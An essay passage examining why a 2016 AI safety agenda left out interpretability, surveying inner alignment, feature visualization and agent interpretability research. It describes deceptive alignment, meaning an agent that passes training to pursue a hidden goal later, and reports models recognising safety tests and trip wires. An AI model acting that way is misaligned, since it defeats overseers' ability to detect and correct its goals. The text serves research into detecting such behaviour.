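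*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave a detailed account of this failure. In its simplest example, an agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in the training mazes is red, so going to the door and going to something red earn the same reward. In a new maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, the agent may go to a blue door, or it may go just as skilfully to a red object that is not a door. In the second case, its ability has carried over to the new maze but the intended goal has not.

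The reward in this example was correct, and the agent could receive it in every training maze, so the first two categories from the 2016 paper do not apply. The third comes closest, because the training mazes were badly chosen and the blue doors are a distributional shift. But Amodei and colleagues defined that category as cases where the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs. Perfect beliefs would not help here, because an agent that seeks red things could know exactly which objects are doors and still walk past them.

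Hubinger and colleagues called the mismatch between the reward and the learned goal the inner alignment problem. They distinguished it from the outer alignment problem, a mismatch between the reward and what the designer intended. Side effects and reward hacking are outer alignment problems.

Their analysis concerned networks that are optimizers in a strict sense, meaning that they search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the network itself. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Many neural networks may be similar, with a large collection of rules of thumb and no goal of their own.

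Why would training ever produce a network that searches? Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy calculation. Suppose training can do a total amount of selecting P, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate networks. It must prepare the network for N situations that each need a different response. Giving the network a search procedure of strength x uses up f(x) of the total. What remains is spread over all N situations, while the search procedure can work at full strength on whichever situation comes up. Each situation therefore gets

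(P − f(x))/N + x.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose P is 1,000 and a search procedure of strength 10 uses up 200 of it. With 10 situations, the network scores 100 without the procedure and 90 with it. With 100 situations, it scores 10 without the procedure and 18 with it. Varied environments therefore favour networks that search, and a network that searches must have something to search for. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that the model rests on many questionable simplifications.

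Behaviour alone may not reveal what the network is searching for. In the red-door mazes, both goals produce identical behaviour throughout training. An experimenter could tell the goals apart by testing the network with one blue door and one red box, but only after guessing that colour mattered. Engineers could also vary the training mazes until only the intended goal earns full reward. But by the rough measure Hubinger and colleagues used, ruling out every simpler alternative becomes exponentially harder as the intended goal grows more complex.

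In the worst case Hubinger and colleagues described, which they called deceptive alignment, the agent's behaviour is actively misleading. For example, an agent on a three-by-three grid earns reward for reaching corner A, but its learned goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It knows that it will run five times and that engineers can correct it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B at once, the engineers change its goal and it reaches B only that once. If it goes to A twice, they leave it alone and it can go to B in the three remaining runs, so it serves its wrong goal best by passing the test. This requires the agent to have a goal that extends beyond the next correction, to have some model of what training is selecting for, and to expect the corrections to stop.

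The 2016 methods for unfamiliar data would help little here, because the grid looks the same on the third run as on the second. More tests of the same kind would only add to the agent's good record. Examining the network might show which corner the agent was aiming for, which is why interpretability matters more for learned goals than for any of the five problems. An engineer can read the formula of a bad objective function, but a learned goal is recorded only in the network.

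Hubinger and colleagues wrote that it would be hard to tell whether a given neural network was an optimizer, because networks had limited interpretability and "optimizer" had no precise definition. They offered theory and no demonstrations, and they were confident that the systems of 2019 were not producing dangerous optimizers of this sort. Researchers who wanted to write about practical systems in 2016 would have had little evidence of the problem to cite.

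"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" touched on the idea but did not make it a category. A footnote discusses hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a top-level agent hands out tasks and rewards to sub-agents. It notes that the sub-agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, compares this to a human's worry about the top-level agent, and calls the analogy "intriguing". The paper's proposal for trip wires says that an agent should leave the trap alone "if its value function is correct", which implies that the fault could lie in the agent as well as in the formula. Christiano, one of the paper's six authors, later gave feedback on the 2019 paper and supplied one of its distinctions.

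A sixth problem about learned goals would have qualified as a cause of accidents. Interpretability would still have been only a means of finding those goals, but it is hard to see how a section about them could have avoided discussing interpretability.

### Was transparency a social concern?

On a rival reading, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists transparency with fairness and privacy because it treats transparency as a question about AI's effects on society. The paper does introduce its list of related problems as work on "the social impacts of AI technologies". Conn made a similar grouping in her remark on the White House symposia, "control, and transparency, and bias".

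Conn's remark is weaker support than it seems, because she put control in the same group, and control is closely tied to accidents. She meant that all three topics mattered for the narrow systems of the time and would matter for more advanced ones later. Her remark therefore shows that transparency was a respectable short-term topic in 2016, which would not have been a reason to leave it out of the paper.

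Being a social concern did not disqualify a topic either. Amodei and colleagues presented accidents as one of AI's potential impacts on society. When Amodei described to Baum the debate among researchers over which social impacts deserve most attention, he likewise mentioned systems that do things nobody intended, then unfair treatment, economic harm and security, but not transparency.

Transparency differs from the other related problems because it concerns something people do not know. Privacy, fairness, security and abuse each concern a harm that somebody might suffer, and policy concerns the economic and social consequences of machine learning. Transparency would have fit poorly on either the list of five problems or the list of related problems, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may have put it on the second simply because that list was looser. The works cited there do not suggest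 a concern with citizens' rights.

### Where a current agenda puts interpretability

A different scheme can include interpretability without treating it as a cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out an agenda that came from a May 2026 meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient. It then splits development into the steps of ordinary safety engineering: specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification.

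In this scheme, reward hacking comes under specification and scalable oversight under control. Interpretability comes under verification, along with deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave and mathematical bounds on its behaviour. Casper and Mindermann also suggested that interpretability could help establish whether a model is lying, by comparing what the model states with what it represents internally as true. They included a model's internal processing among the things that engineers could monitor while it runs.

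Casper and Mindermann considered it unclear how much practical value interpretability adds to simpler methods, though some leading developers already use it to supplement their tests of whether a model behaves as intended. They had doubts at least as serious about testing behaviour. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs so often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test that Apollo concluded the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. A model can detect a test without having a hidden goal, and Casper and Mindermann noted that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. But the case shows how the problem in the grid example could arise in practice.

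The 2026 agenda shows that calling interpretability a means is no reason to leave it out, unless the list is only for causes. But the agenda is not evidence of what six people thought a decade earlier, and much of what it covers had not happened yet. Two of the 2016 authors also used a different scheme when they helped write another agenda in 2021. The 2016 scheme covers the process of building a system only from choosing an objective to learning from data. Amodei and colleagues could have added a fourth place where things go wrong, when somebody has to judge the finished system and decide whether to use it.

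## Did the focus on reinforcement learning push interpretability out?

If "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" chose its problems with acting agents in mind, interpretability may have looked like research on a different kind of system, since its pictures came from image classifiers.

### How far was the paper about agents?

Amodei and colleagues named three trends that made accidents more pressing: the growing promise of reinforcement learning (RL), which they put first, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. They wrote that some of their problems "only make sense in the context of RL", and that distributional shift and scalable oversight become more complicated in RL. In their conclusion, they described the paper as being about machine learning systems "and particularly reinforcement learning agents".

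*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* expresses less concern about systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech recognisers, than about machines that control industrial processes, where people may be unable to step in. By that reasoning, an image classifier is also fairly harmless. None of the four works the paper cites under transparency examined an agent. Three studied image classifiers, and the fourth, Olah's *Visualizing Representations*, also looked at networks that handle text.

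Amodei's interest in RL was recent, however, and was not what had brought him to AI safety. In the interview that Conn published, he gave two examples of failures in supervised learning before he mentioned RL. The first was speech recognisers, which he had worked on before joining OpenAI. They did very well on unaccented American speech with a clean background and terribly on accented or noisy speech. The second was the Google photo software.

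"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has the same mixture. Amodei and colleagues said they would concentrate on "either RL agents or supervised learning systems", and their section on distributional shift is mostly about supervised learning. Its formal set-up is a model that predicts output y from input x, and its examples include a language model that produces offensive text while confident that it is fine. One of the paper's authors had found in speech recognition that training on many kinds of data helps a model cope with new kinds.

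Even reward hacking, despite its name, occurs outside reinforcement learning. An advertising program that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, until clicks no longer measure which adverts are useful. In another case, a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, was used to design a circuit that kept time. It instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

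### Looking inside an Atari agent

Researchers could already inspect RL agents when "Concrete Problems" appeared in June 2016. That February, *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) examined networks that had learned to play three Atari video games.

The networks were deep Q-networks, or DQNs. A DQN looks at the screen and estimates, for each possible action, how much reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes that action. This estimate is written Q(s, a), for action a in state s. Training moves it towards

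r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The network that computes Q is a convolutional network, the same broad type that researchers were using to classify images. RL changes how engineers train the network and what its outputs mean, but the result is still a network that somebody can examine.

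Zahavy and colleagues let each trained agent play and collected 120,000 game states. For each state they recorded the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network computes just before its output. They then used t-SNE to draw maps that placed states with similar activations close together, and coloured the maps by features of the game, such as the oxygen a submarine had left. They also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the network's estimate.

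In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map showed that the agent first dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as possible. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers, and the DQN scored about 5,000 points, compared with roughly 100,000 for human experts. Saliency maps partly explained the low score. In some states the network detected a diver but the agent shot at it as if it were an enemy, and in others the network didn't detect the diver at all. The agent never collected more than two divers, so it never found the large bonus for surfacing with six.

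Zahavy and colleagues' most relevant finding for safety was that the network's estimates in Breakout depended on the score digits on the screen, although these have no effect on the ball. A player who clears all the bricks gets a second screen that differs from the first only in the score. The best agents of the time earned about 450 of a possible 896 points, roughly one screen's worth. The researchers suspected that the agent could not carry its skill over to the second screen because the digits had changed.

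That would be a case of distributional shift. By looking inside the network, the researchers found a possible cause and a possible simple remedy, cropping out the score. Watching the agent play would have shown only that it did badly on the second screen. But they recommended the remedy without reporting a test of it, so the diagnosis was still a hypothesis.

Zahavy and colleagues had little earlier work to build on. They wrote that RL researchers were less familiar with visualization, and they described only two previous attempts. Their experiment was not obscure, since they published it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. But the agenda's entry on transparency does not cite it, and its authors may not have known about it.

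### Olah's own attempt

Olah later worked on RL agents himself. He guided the research that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described in *Understanding RL Vision*, and contributed many of its ideas. They also thanked Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 agenda with Olah, for discussions.

Their agent played CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character dodges enemies and traps to reach a coin at the end. After about two billion steps of training, the agent failed about one level in 200. Its network chose actions and also estimated the chance of reaching the coin, discounted somewhat for the time it would take.

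Feature visualization, which had worked well on image classifiers, failed almost completely. Beyond the network's first layer it gave "only featureless clouds of color", and none of the variations Hilton and colleagues tried made much difference. They believed this was because CoinRun requires little visual skill. The agent could recognise objects from small patterns of pixels, a method that is reliable within the game but can give unpredictable results on the artificial images that feature visualization generates.

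This is probably the best evidence that the focus on RL mattered. Anyone who had tried the best-known interpretability method on an agent in 2016 might well have been disappointed. But nothing suggests that Olah or his co-authors had tried it by then.

Two other methods worked better. The researchers collected real frames from the game that strongly activated each feature, and they used attribution, which divides the network's estimate of the chance of success among the features it has detected. At one moment the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

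Hilton and colleagues then checked whether they had identified the features correctly, by removing them. Each feature corresponded to a direction v in the network's activations. They changed the weights so that the next layer received, in place of the activations a,

a − (v·a / ‖v‖²) v,

which is a with its component along v taken out. If v really was how the network detected buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play normally. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

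| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits had nearly the intended effect. Some enemies change direction, which may explain the extra failures at enemies moving right. The original agent failed at buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels when the researchers made them invisible, so the edited agent must have had ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the buzzsaw feature.

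Variety in training also seemed to make agents easier to understand. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, and two of the researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. The average rose from 20% for agents trained on 100 levels to 84% for those trained on 100,000, while the share of unseen levels completed rose from about 63% to 99%. The judgements were rough (for one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features and the other 8.75%), and the researchers called their hypothesis about variety "highly unproven". If it is right, the simple game environments that RL researchers often used in 2016 may have produced agents that were unusually hard to interpret.

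Hilton and colleagues wanted to study interpretability in RL because they expected RL to be part of increasingly influential AI systems. They thought people should be able to examine RL models and understand how they might fail. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) starts from a similar expectation about RL but does not conclude that interpretability should be studied.

### Finding a plan inside an agent

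More recent work has examined what an agent is about to do, not just the objects it sees. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent was "model-free", meaning that its designers had not given it an explicit model for predicting the results of its actions. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned to plan anyway.

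They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own movements. A probe scored each possible answer with a weighted sum of the 32 numbers that one of the network's layers holds for the square, using weights learned for that answer. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve a plan.

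A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the desired direction at the start of the long one. They did this for the agent's own route in 200 levels and for a box's route in another 200. When they edited the network's last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time in the agent-route levels and 80.6% in the box-route levels. Random edits of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

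The 2016 agenda proposed penalising agents for planning to overwrite their reward functions. The Sokoban result is relevant because it suggests that people might be able to read plans even in agents that have no explicit model for making predictions. But it is far from showing that people could read a plan to tamper with a reward. The researchers had to guess in advance which facts the agent would represent, and they wrote that nobody yet knew whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

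None of this was available in June 2016. Researchers introduced linear probes later that year, and the type of agent in the Sokoban study dates from 2019. A section on interpretability for RL agents would therefore have had very little research to cover, and the best example was perhaps *Graying the black box*.

But a shortage of research on agents did not keep other topics out of the paper. In the section on distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues discussed how an RL agent should react when it is unsure of what it perceives. In a noisy room, for instance, it might move closer to the person speaking. They wrote that RL techniques made little use of such information, and they called this an exciting and "mostly unexplored challenge". Their interest in RL helps explain why the examples are about robots and vases, and it may have made pictures from image classifiers seem remote from the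 subject. It does not explain why they didn't present the lack of research on looking inside agents as a similar opportunity.

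## Was interpretability too immature in 2016?

By June 2016, researchers had made more progress looking inside image classifiers than inside agents. But much of that work consisted of making pictures and judging them by eye. Amodei and colleagues may have thought this was too little to base a research problem on.

### Making a picture of what a unit responds to

The best-known method was feature visualization, which uses the same calculus as training. A network is a very long formula, and an engineer can calculate how a small change to one number in it would affect the numbers that come after. In feature visualization, researchers use this calculation to adjust an image while keeping the trained network fixed, instead of adjusting the network while keeping the examples fixed, as engineers do in training.

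1. The researcher chooses a unit, which is one of the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. It may be an output, such as the score for "banana", or a number in a middle layer whose role nobody knows.
2. The researcher starts from an image of random noise. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski and colleagues used images 227 pixels square with three colours, so each image was a list of 154,587 numbers.
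3. The computer works out the gradient, which gives, for each of those numbers, how much a small change would raise the unit's activation.
4. It changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times.

The method usually fails when done this way. The activation rises, but the image consists of extreme pixel values, fine noise and scraps of pattern with no overall shape. Yosinski and colleagues called such features "hacks". Nguyen and colleagues explained that there are so many possible images that some will strongly activate a unit without resembling anything it learned to detect. These images are closely related to the adversarial examples that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" raised as a concern.

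Nobody fully understood why fine noise in particular dominated. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested an explanation based on the first layer of a network they examined, where units that detect coarse patterns had an average activation of 90 and units that detect fine patterns averaged 5.4. Later layers may therefore have to multiply the fine-pattern signals by larger weights to use them, and the gradient would then favour changes to fine detail.

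The remedy is to penalise unnatural images. The researcher looks for the image x that maximises

a(x) − R(x),

where a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less like a photograph. In practice, Yosinski and colleagues corrected the image after each step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x).

Here ∂a/∂x is the gradient, η is the step size, and r is the correction. They used four corrections, which shrank all the pixel values, blurred the image, erased the faintest pixels, and erased those that contributed least to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of correction strengths and kept four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles.

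The penalty makes the pictures legible but harder to trust, because a finished picture depends on both what the unit responds to and what the penalty allows, and people chose the penalty by looking at the results. Nguyen and colleagues likewise picked the settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was, so they could not use activation to identify the pictures that made sense.

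### What the three cited works showed

Besides Olah's essay of January 2015, the agenda's line on transparency cites three technical works, all of which used this method.

*Inceptionism* was the earliest of these to attract wide attention. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from noise, required neighbouring pixels to be correlated as they are in photographs, and produced recognisable images of bananas. Their images of dumbbells also contained arms. They concluded that the network had not separated the dumbbell from the person lifting it, and suggested that it might never have been shown a dumbbell on its own.

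This was probably the best argument in 2016 for interpretability as a safety tool. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the fault, because if nearly all the training photographs include arms, the test photographs probably do too. But Mordvintsev and colleagues offered their diagnosis only as a "maybe", and did not report searching the training data or trying the network on dumbbells lying alone on the floor. The pictures suggest that arms raise the score for "dumbbell", but they don't show that the network would miss a dumbbell without them.

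Yosinski and colleagues released free software that displayed the activations in every layer of a network while a user moved objects in front of a webcam. Their network had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, none of which was "face", but a group of units in its fifth layer responded to faces, including those of cats and lions. Training had apparently produced a face detector because faces help in recognising other things. Another group responded most strongly to dog faces, but also to flowers. A researcher who looked only at the nine training images that activated this group most would have missed the response to flowers.

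Yosinski and colleagues also observed something close to distributional shift, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A webcam pointed at an ordinary room often shows nothing from the network's 1,000 categories. They had expected the network to give steady, low probabilities in such cases, but the probabilities jumped about, often in response to nothing more than camera noise. The software helped locate the problem by showing that the last three layers were sensitive to tiny changes, while much of the earlier processing was stable. This was a small observation, and they did not try to fix the problem.

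Nguyen and colleagues replaced the hand-made penalties with a second network, called a generator, that had learned to turn a short code y into a realistic image G(y). They searched for the code that maximises

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where the last term, with λ set to 0.005, discourages extreme codes. The search could only produce images that the generator was able to draw, so the pictures looked almost real. They thought this could settle questions that photographs leave open. If a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, nobody can tell whether the grass matters. If a picture built from scratch to excite the unit also contains grass, it probably does.

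But the generator had also learned from photographs, so the grass might have come from the generator instead. Nguyen and colleagues argued that the overall structure in their pictures came from the network under study. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reviewed such methods in *Feature Visualization* and wrote that learned generators gave the most photorealistic results but could leave it unclear which network a detail came from. The generator also worked less well on networks designed differently from the one it had been built around.

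### What the pictures could not show

None of these works explained how units combine to produce a decision. Yosinski and colleagues used a network nearly identical to AlexNet, a well-known classifier with 60 million parameters. Even a picture of every unit in that network would not show which later units use each unit's output, or what they do with it.

The units may not even have been the right parts to study. Seventeen months after the agenda appeared, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert showed one that responded to the faces of cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars. They suggested studying combinations of units instead, which can be thought of as directions in a space with one dimension for each unit. But they said they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether any were especially meaningful.

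A genuine picture could also mislead. In another of their examples, the standard method gave an image with eyes and downward curves, so a researcher might conclude that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they generated several pictures that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upwards. The unit responded mostly to the texture of fur, and a spoon with a similar texture and colour activated it too. Researchers already knew in 2016 that one unit could respond to several kinds of thing. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), by Nguyen, Yosinski and others, was an attempt to show this variety, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert judged that it had limited success.

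Other methods also had weaknesses. A researcher can cover part of a photograph with a box and see how much the network's answer changes, on the assumption that covering an important part will change it most. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), published the same month as the agenda, reported that the colour of the box affected which parts seemed important. That is worrying, since an explanation of how the network handles the original photograph should not depend on the colour of the box.

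### Did a topic have to be mature?

Interpretability was immature in 2016 and remained so for some time. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) still described researchers as "certainly at the very beginning of truly understanding" how convolutional networks reach decisions.

But a topic did not have to be mature to be one of the five problems. Side effects and reward hacking had little literature behind them, and Amodei and colleagues described their own suggestions for these problems as "preliminary ideas that have not been fully fleshed out".

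"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses the natural idea of penalising a robot for changing its environment, and notes that this requires defining "change to the environment". If the penalty is the distance between the room's present state and its starting state, the robot would resist every change, including those that people make. Comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing works better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. Both measures also depend on how the room is described, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing.

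"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising a robot for its influence, using a measure called empowerment. This is the largest amount of information that an agent's possible actions could carry about the future state of its environment. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, and one with a key has more. But an agent whose only choice is whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses has just one bit of empowerment, because it has only two options. The penalty might also lead a robot to smash a vase to get rid of the option of smashing it later.

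"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" included side effects despite the failures of methods for addressing them, and presented those failures as a starting point for research. In June 2016, by comparison, interpretability had working software that anyone could download, and several independent groups were improving on one another's results. If poor methods had been enough to exclude a topic, side effects should have been excluded before interpretability.

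### The missing definition

A better version of the tractability argument is that a research problem needs a clear statement more than it needs promising methods. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could state the side effects problem precisely without having a solution: an agent whose reward ignores part of its environment may do great damage there for a tiny gain. It is much harder to say what it would mean to understand a network.

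Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, San Diego, made this complaint at that June's New York workshop on human interpretability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, wrote that interpretability "has no formal technical meaning". Papers announced that their models were interpretable without saying what they meant by it, and he thought the word covered several distinct ideas. (He later revised the paper, which cites a web page he consulted in February 2017, so some of the wording may be more recent than the agenda.)

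Lipton divided the ideas into two families. In the first, which he called transparency, people understand how the model works. This could mean any of three things:

- A person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Large decision trees fail this test as surely as large neural networks do, because they have too many steps.
- Each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. Simple models seem to do well here, but the meanings can be fragile. A model's weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.
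- People understand the training procedure, and can prove, for instance, that it will always reach the same solution. Neural networks fail this test.

Lipton's second family was post-hoc explanation, which gives people useful information about a trained model without necessarily revealing how it works. He put the pictures from *Inceptionism* in this family. Human explanations also belong in it, since people give reasons for their decisions though their brains are opaque by all three standards above.

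Lipton warned that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially if engineers optimise them to satisfy an audience. One research group had trained a model on human players' explanations to describe a game-playing agent's strategy in words. Lipton pointed out that the model's explanations could sound plausible without faithfully describing the agent's decisions. He also argued that when researchers have formulated a problem badly, "neither algorithms nor experiments are sufficient" to fix it.

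Nothing shows that a similar view shaped "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, though it would have been a respectable reason to leave interpretability out. The paper cites Lipton only as a co-author of a survey on privacy. Its one-line question about transparency is loose enough to cover every sense of interpretability he distinguished.

The lack of a definition doesn't fully explain why interpretability was left out, because side effects lacked one too. Amodei and colleagues said the challenge was to define "change to the environment", proposed several candidate definitions, and showed what was wrong with each. They could have treated interpretability the same way. Lipton did much of this work in a workshop paper, so it was feasible.

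Lipton also offered a link between interpretability and accidents that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could have used. He observed that people ask for interpretability when a model's formal objective doesn't capture the real consequences of using it. The mismatch may arise because the true goal is hard to write as a formula, or because conditions in use differ from those in training. "Concrete Problems" covers both situations, under wrong objective functions and distributional shift.

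One of his examples would have fitted the agenda well. A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. This matched the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive. The model's accuracy on past patients would not reveal this problem, but someone who could see how the model used asthma might catch it in time.

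I think the remaining strength of the tractability argument is mostly that mistakes are harder to notice in interpretability than in work on a problem like side effects. Researchers can see that a vase is broken without having a definition of side effects. But a researcher who concludes from a convincing picture that a unit detects dogs' heads, when it really detects fur, has no obvious sign of the error. Nguyen and colleagues conceded that there was "no way to rigorously measure human-interpretability", but said that this was no reason to stop improving the pictures. That is sensible for researchers who already work on the subject. It may have been less persuasive to six authors choosing problems for sceptical colleagues, though this is an inference.

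### Methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods can do some of what was impossible in 2016. In the puzzle game Sokoban, researchers have read an agent's plan from its activations and changed its route by editing them. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* addressed how parts combine. According to *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, the paper traced hidden reasoning steps and the planning of rhymed poetry in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

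A recent method produces words instead of pictures. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses a language model's current activations to estimate what the model is disposed to output later. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, h, for each token. Every layer updates this list, and the last layer's version determines the next token.

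Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the list at a given layer affects the final layer's list, both for the same token and for later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand passages of text:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

To inspect a particular moment, they multiply the current list by J and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. Averaging separates what the model is generally ready to express from what it happens to be about to write in one passage.

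When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which it wrote. In other cases, the lens indicated that the model had detected a bug in some code, or hidden instructions in search results that were meant to hijack it.

Gurnee and colleagues could partly check the lens against answers they already knew. For a model that had been given a habit of exploiting biases in the systems that score its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". For another that was disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". They also tested whether these internal representations affect behaviour. During some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When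 the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had raised the concern that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it, and the lens gave researchers a way to look for that recognition directly.

They said the lens captures the underlying structure only approximately. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that a single token can express, and many important concepts need several. In about the first third of the model's layers, the lens's output is mostly noise. The lens also misses most of what the model represents, and the model can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences when researchers suppress the part the lens does pick out. An auditor who finds no alarming words on the lens's list therefore cannot conclude that the model is safe.

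## Did the demand for ready experiments rule interpretability out?

Amodei and colleagues wrote that they wanted to highlight a few safety problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. In their conclusion, they called the approaches they had discussed "highly amenable to concrete experimental work". Of the five possible explanations, the demand for ready experiments comes closest to a rule they stated. If interpretability could not meet that rule, this would largely explain its omission.

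### The five proposed experiments

Each of the five problem sections ends with a paragraph headed "Potential Experiments".

| Problem | Proposed task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Move a block through a toy environment full of vases, in a new random layout each time | The agent avoids the vases although nobody told it to |
| Reward hacking | Pursue a goal in a world with a "delusion box", which lets the agent distort its own perception | The agent achieves the real goal and not just the appearance of it |
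| Scalable oversight | Balance a pole on a cart, with the reward shown on a random 10% of attempts | The agent learns nearly as fast as one that sees every reward |
| Safe exploration | Learn in a set of toy environments with different kinds of pitfall | A single design of agent learns to avoid catastrophe in all of them |
| Distributional shift | Train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and test it on noisy and accented speech | Its confidence matches its accuracy, with no loss on the original data |

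In the experiments for all five problems, the experimenter knows the right answer or can look it up. For example, she put the vases in the room, has the rewards the agent did not see, and has correct transcripts of the accented speech.

Some of the proposals were readier than others. Anyone with a speech recogniser could have started on the last one immediately. For safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues wrote only that a suite of toy environments "might be helpful". They described earlier work on reward hacking as mostly theoretical, and thought that experiments designed to induce the problem might clarify the topic. So a topic could qualify without an existing experiment if somebody could describe one worth building.

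"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also predicts that the first experiments will be easy. After the pole and cart, a researcher could move on to Atari games, where the agent might ask to see its score at a few well-chosen moments, such as when an enemy ship blows up. A real robot might come next, with a person supplying the rewards.

### Whom the experiments were meant to persuade

Amodei was pleased that Oren Etzioni approved of the paper. In the interview that Conn published, he said he thought sceptics like Etzioni had liked it because their doubts about long-term risk had largely been about vagueness ("well how do you work on this?"), and the paper posed the problems in a way that let a researcher "actually sit down and write a paper on it". He said that he and his colleagues intended to write such papers. The press had also been kinder than he expected, with headlines like "Google Gets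 Practical About AI Concerns".

The same worry about vagueness appears in the documents of that June. Olah wrote in his announcement that most previous discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues thought that arguing from extreme scenarios could make discussions imprecise, and described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work as more philosophical than their own.

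Amodei told Baum that his disagreement with people who worried about superintelligence was "more tactical". He did not rule out their scenarios, and he thought side effects or reward hacking in an extremely powerful system could lead to some of them. But he thought the "empirical feedback loop" was very important, in which a researcher suspects that a system has a problem, tests it, finds that it has one part of the problem but not another, and tries again. He hoped interesting results would draw more people into the field.

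Interpretability studied networks that already existed, so it was not speculative in the way that bothered these readers. The lack of feedback was a more serious difficulty, because researchers who judged pictures by eye did not find out whether they were right. If the demand for experiments counted against interpretability, it was probably for this reason, though none of the authors said so.

### Most of the list becomes a set of scored tasks

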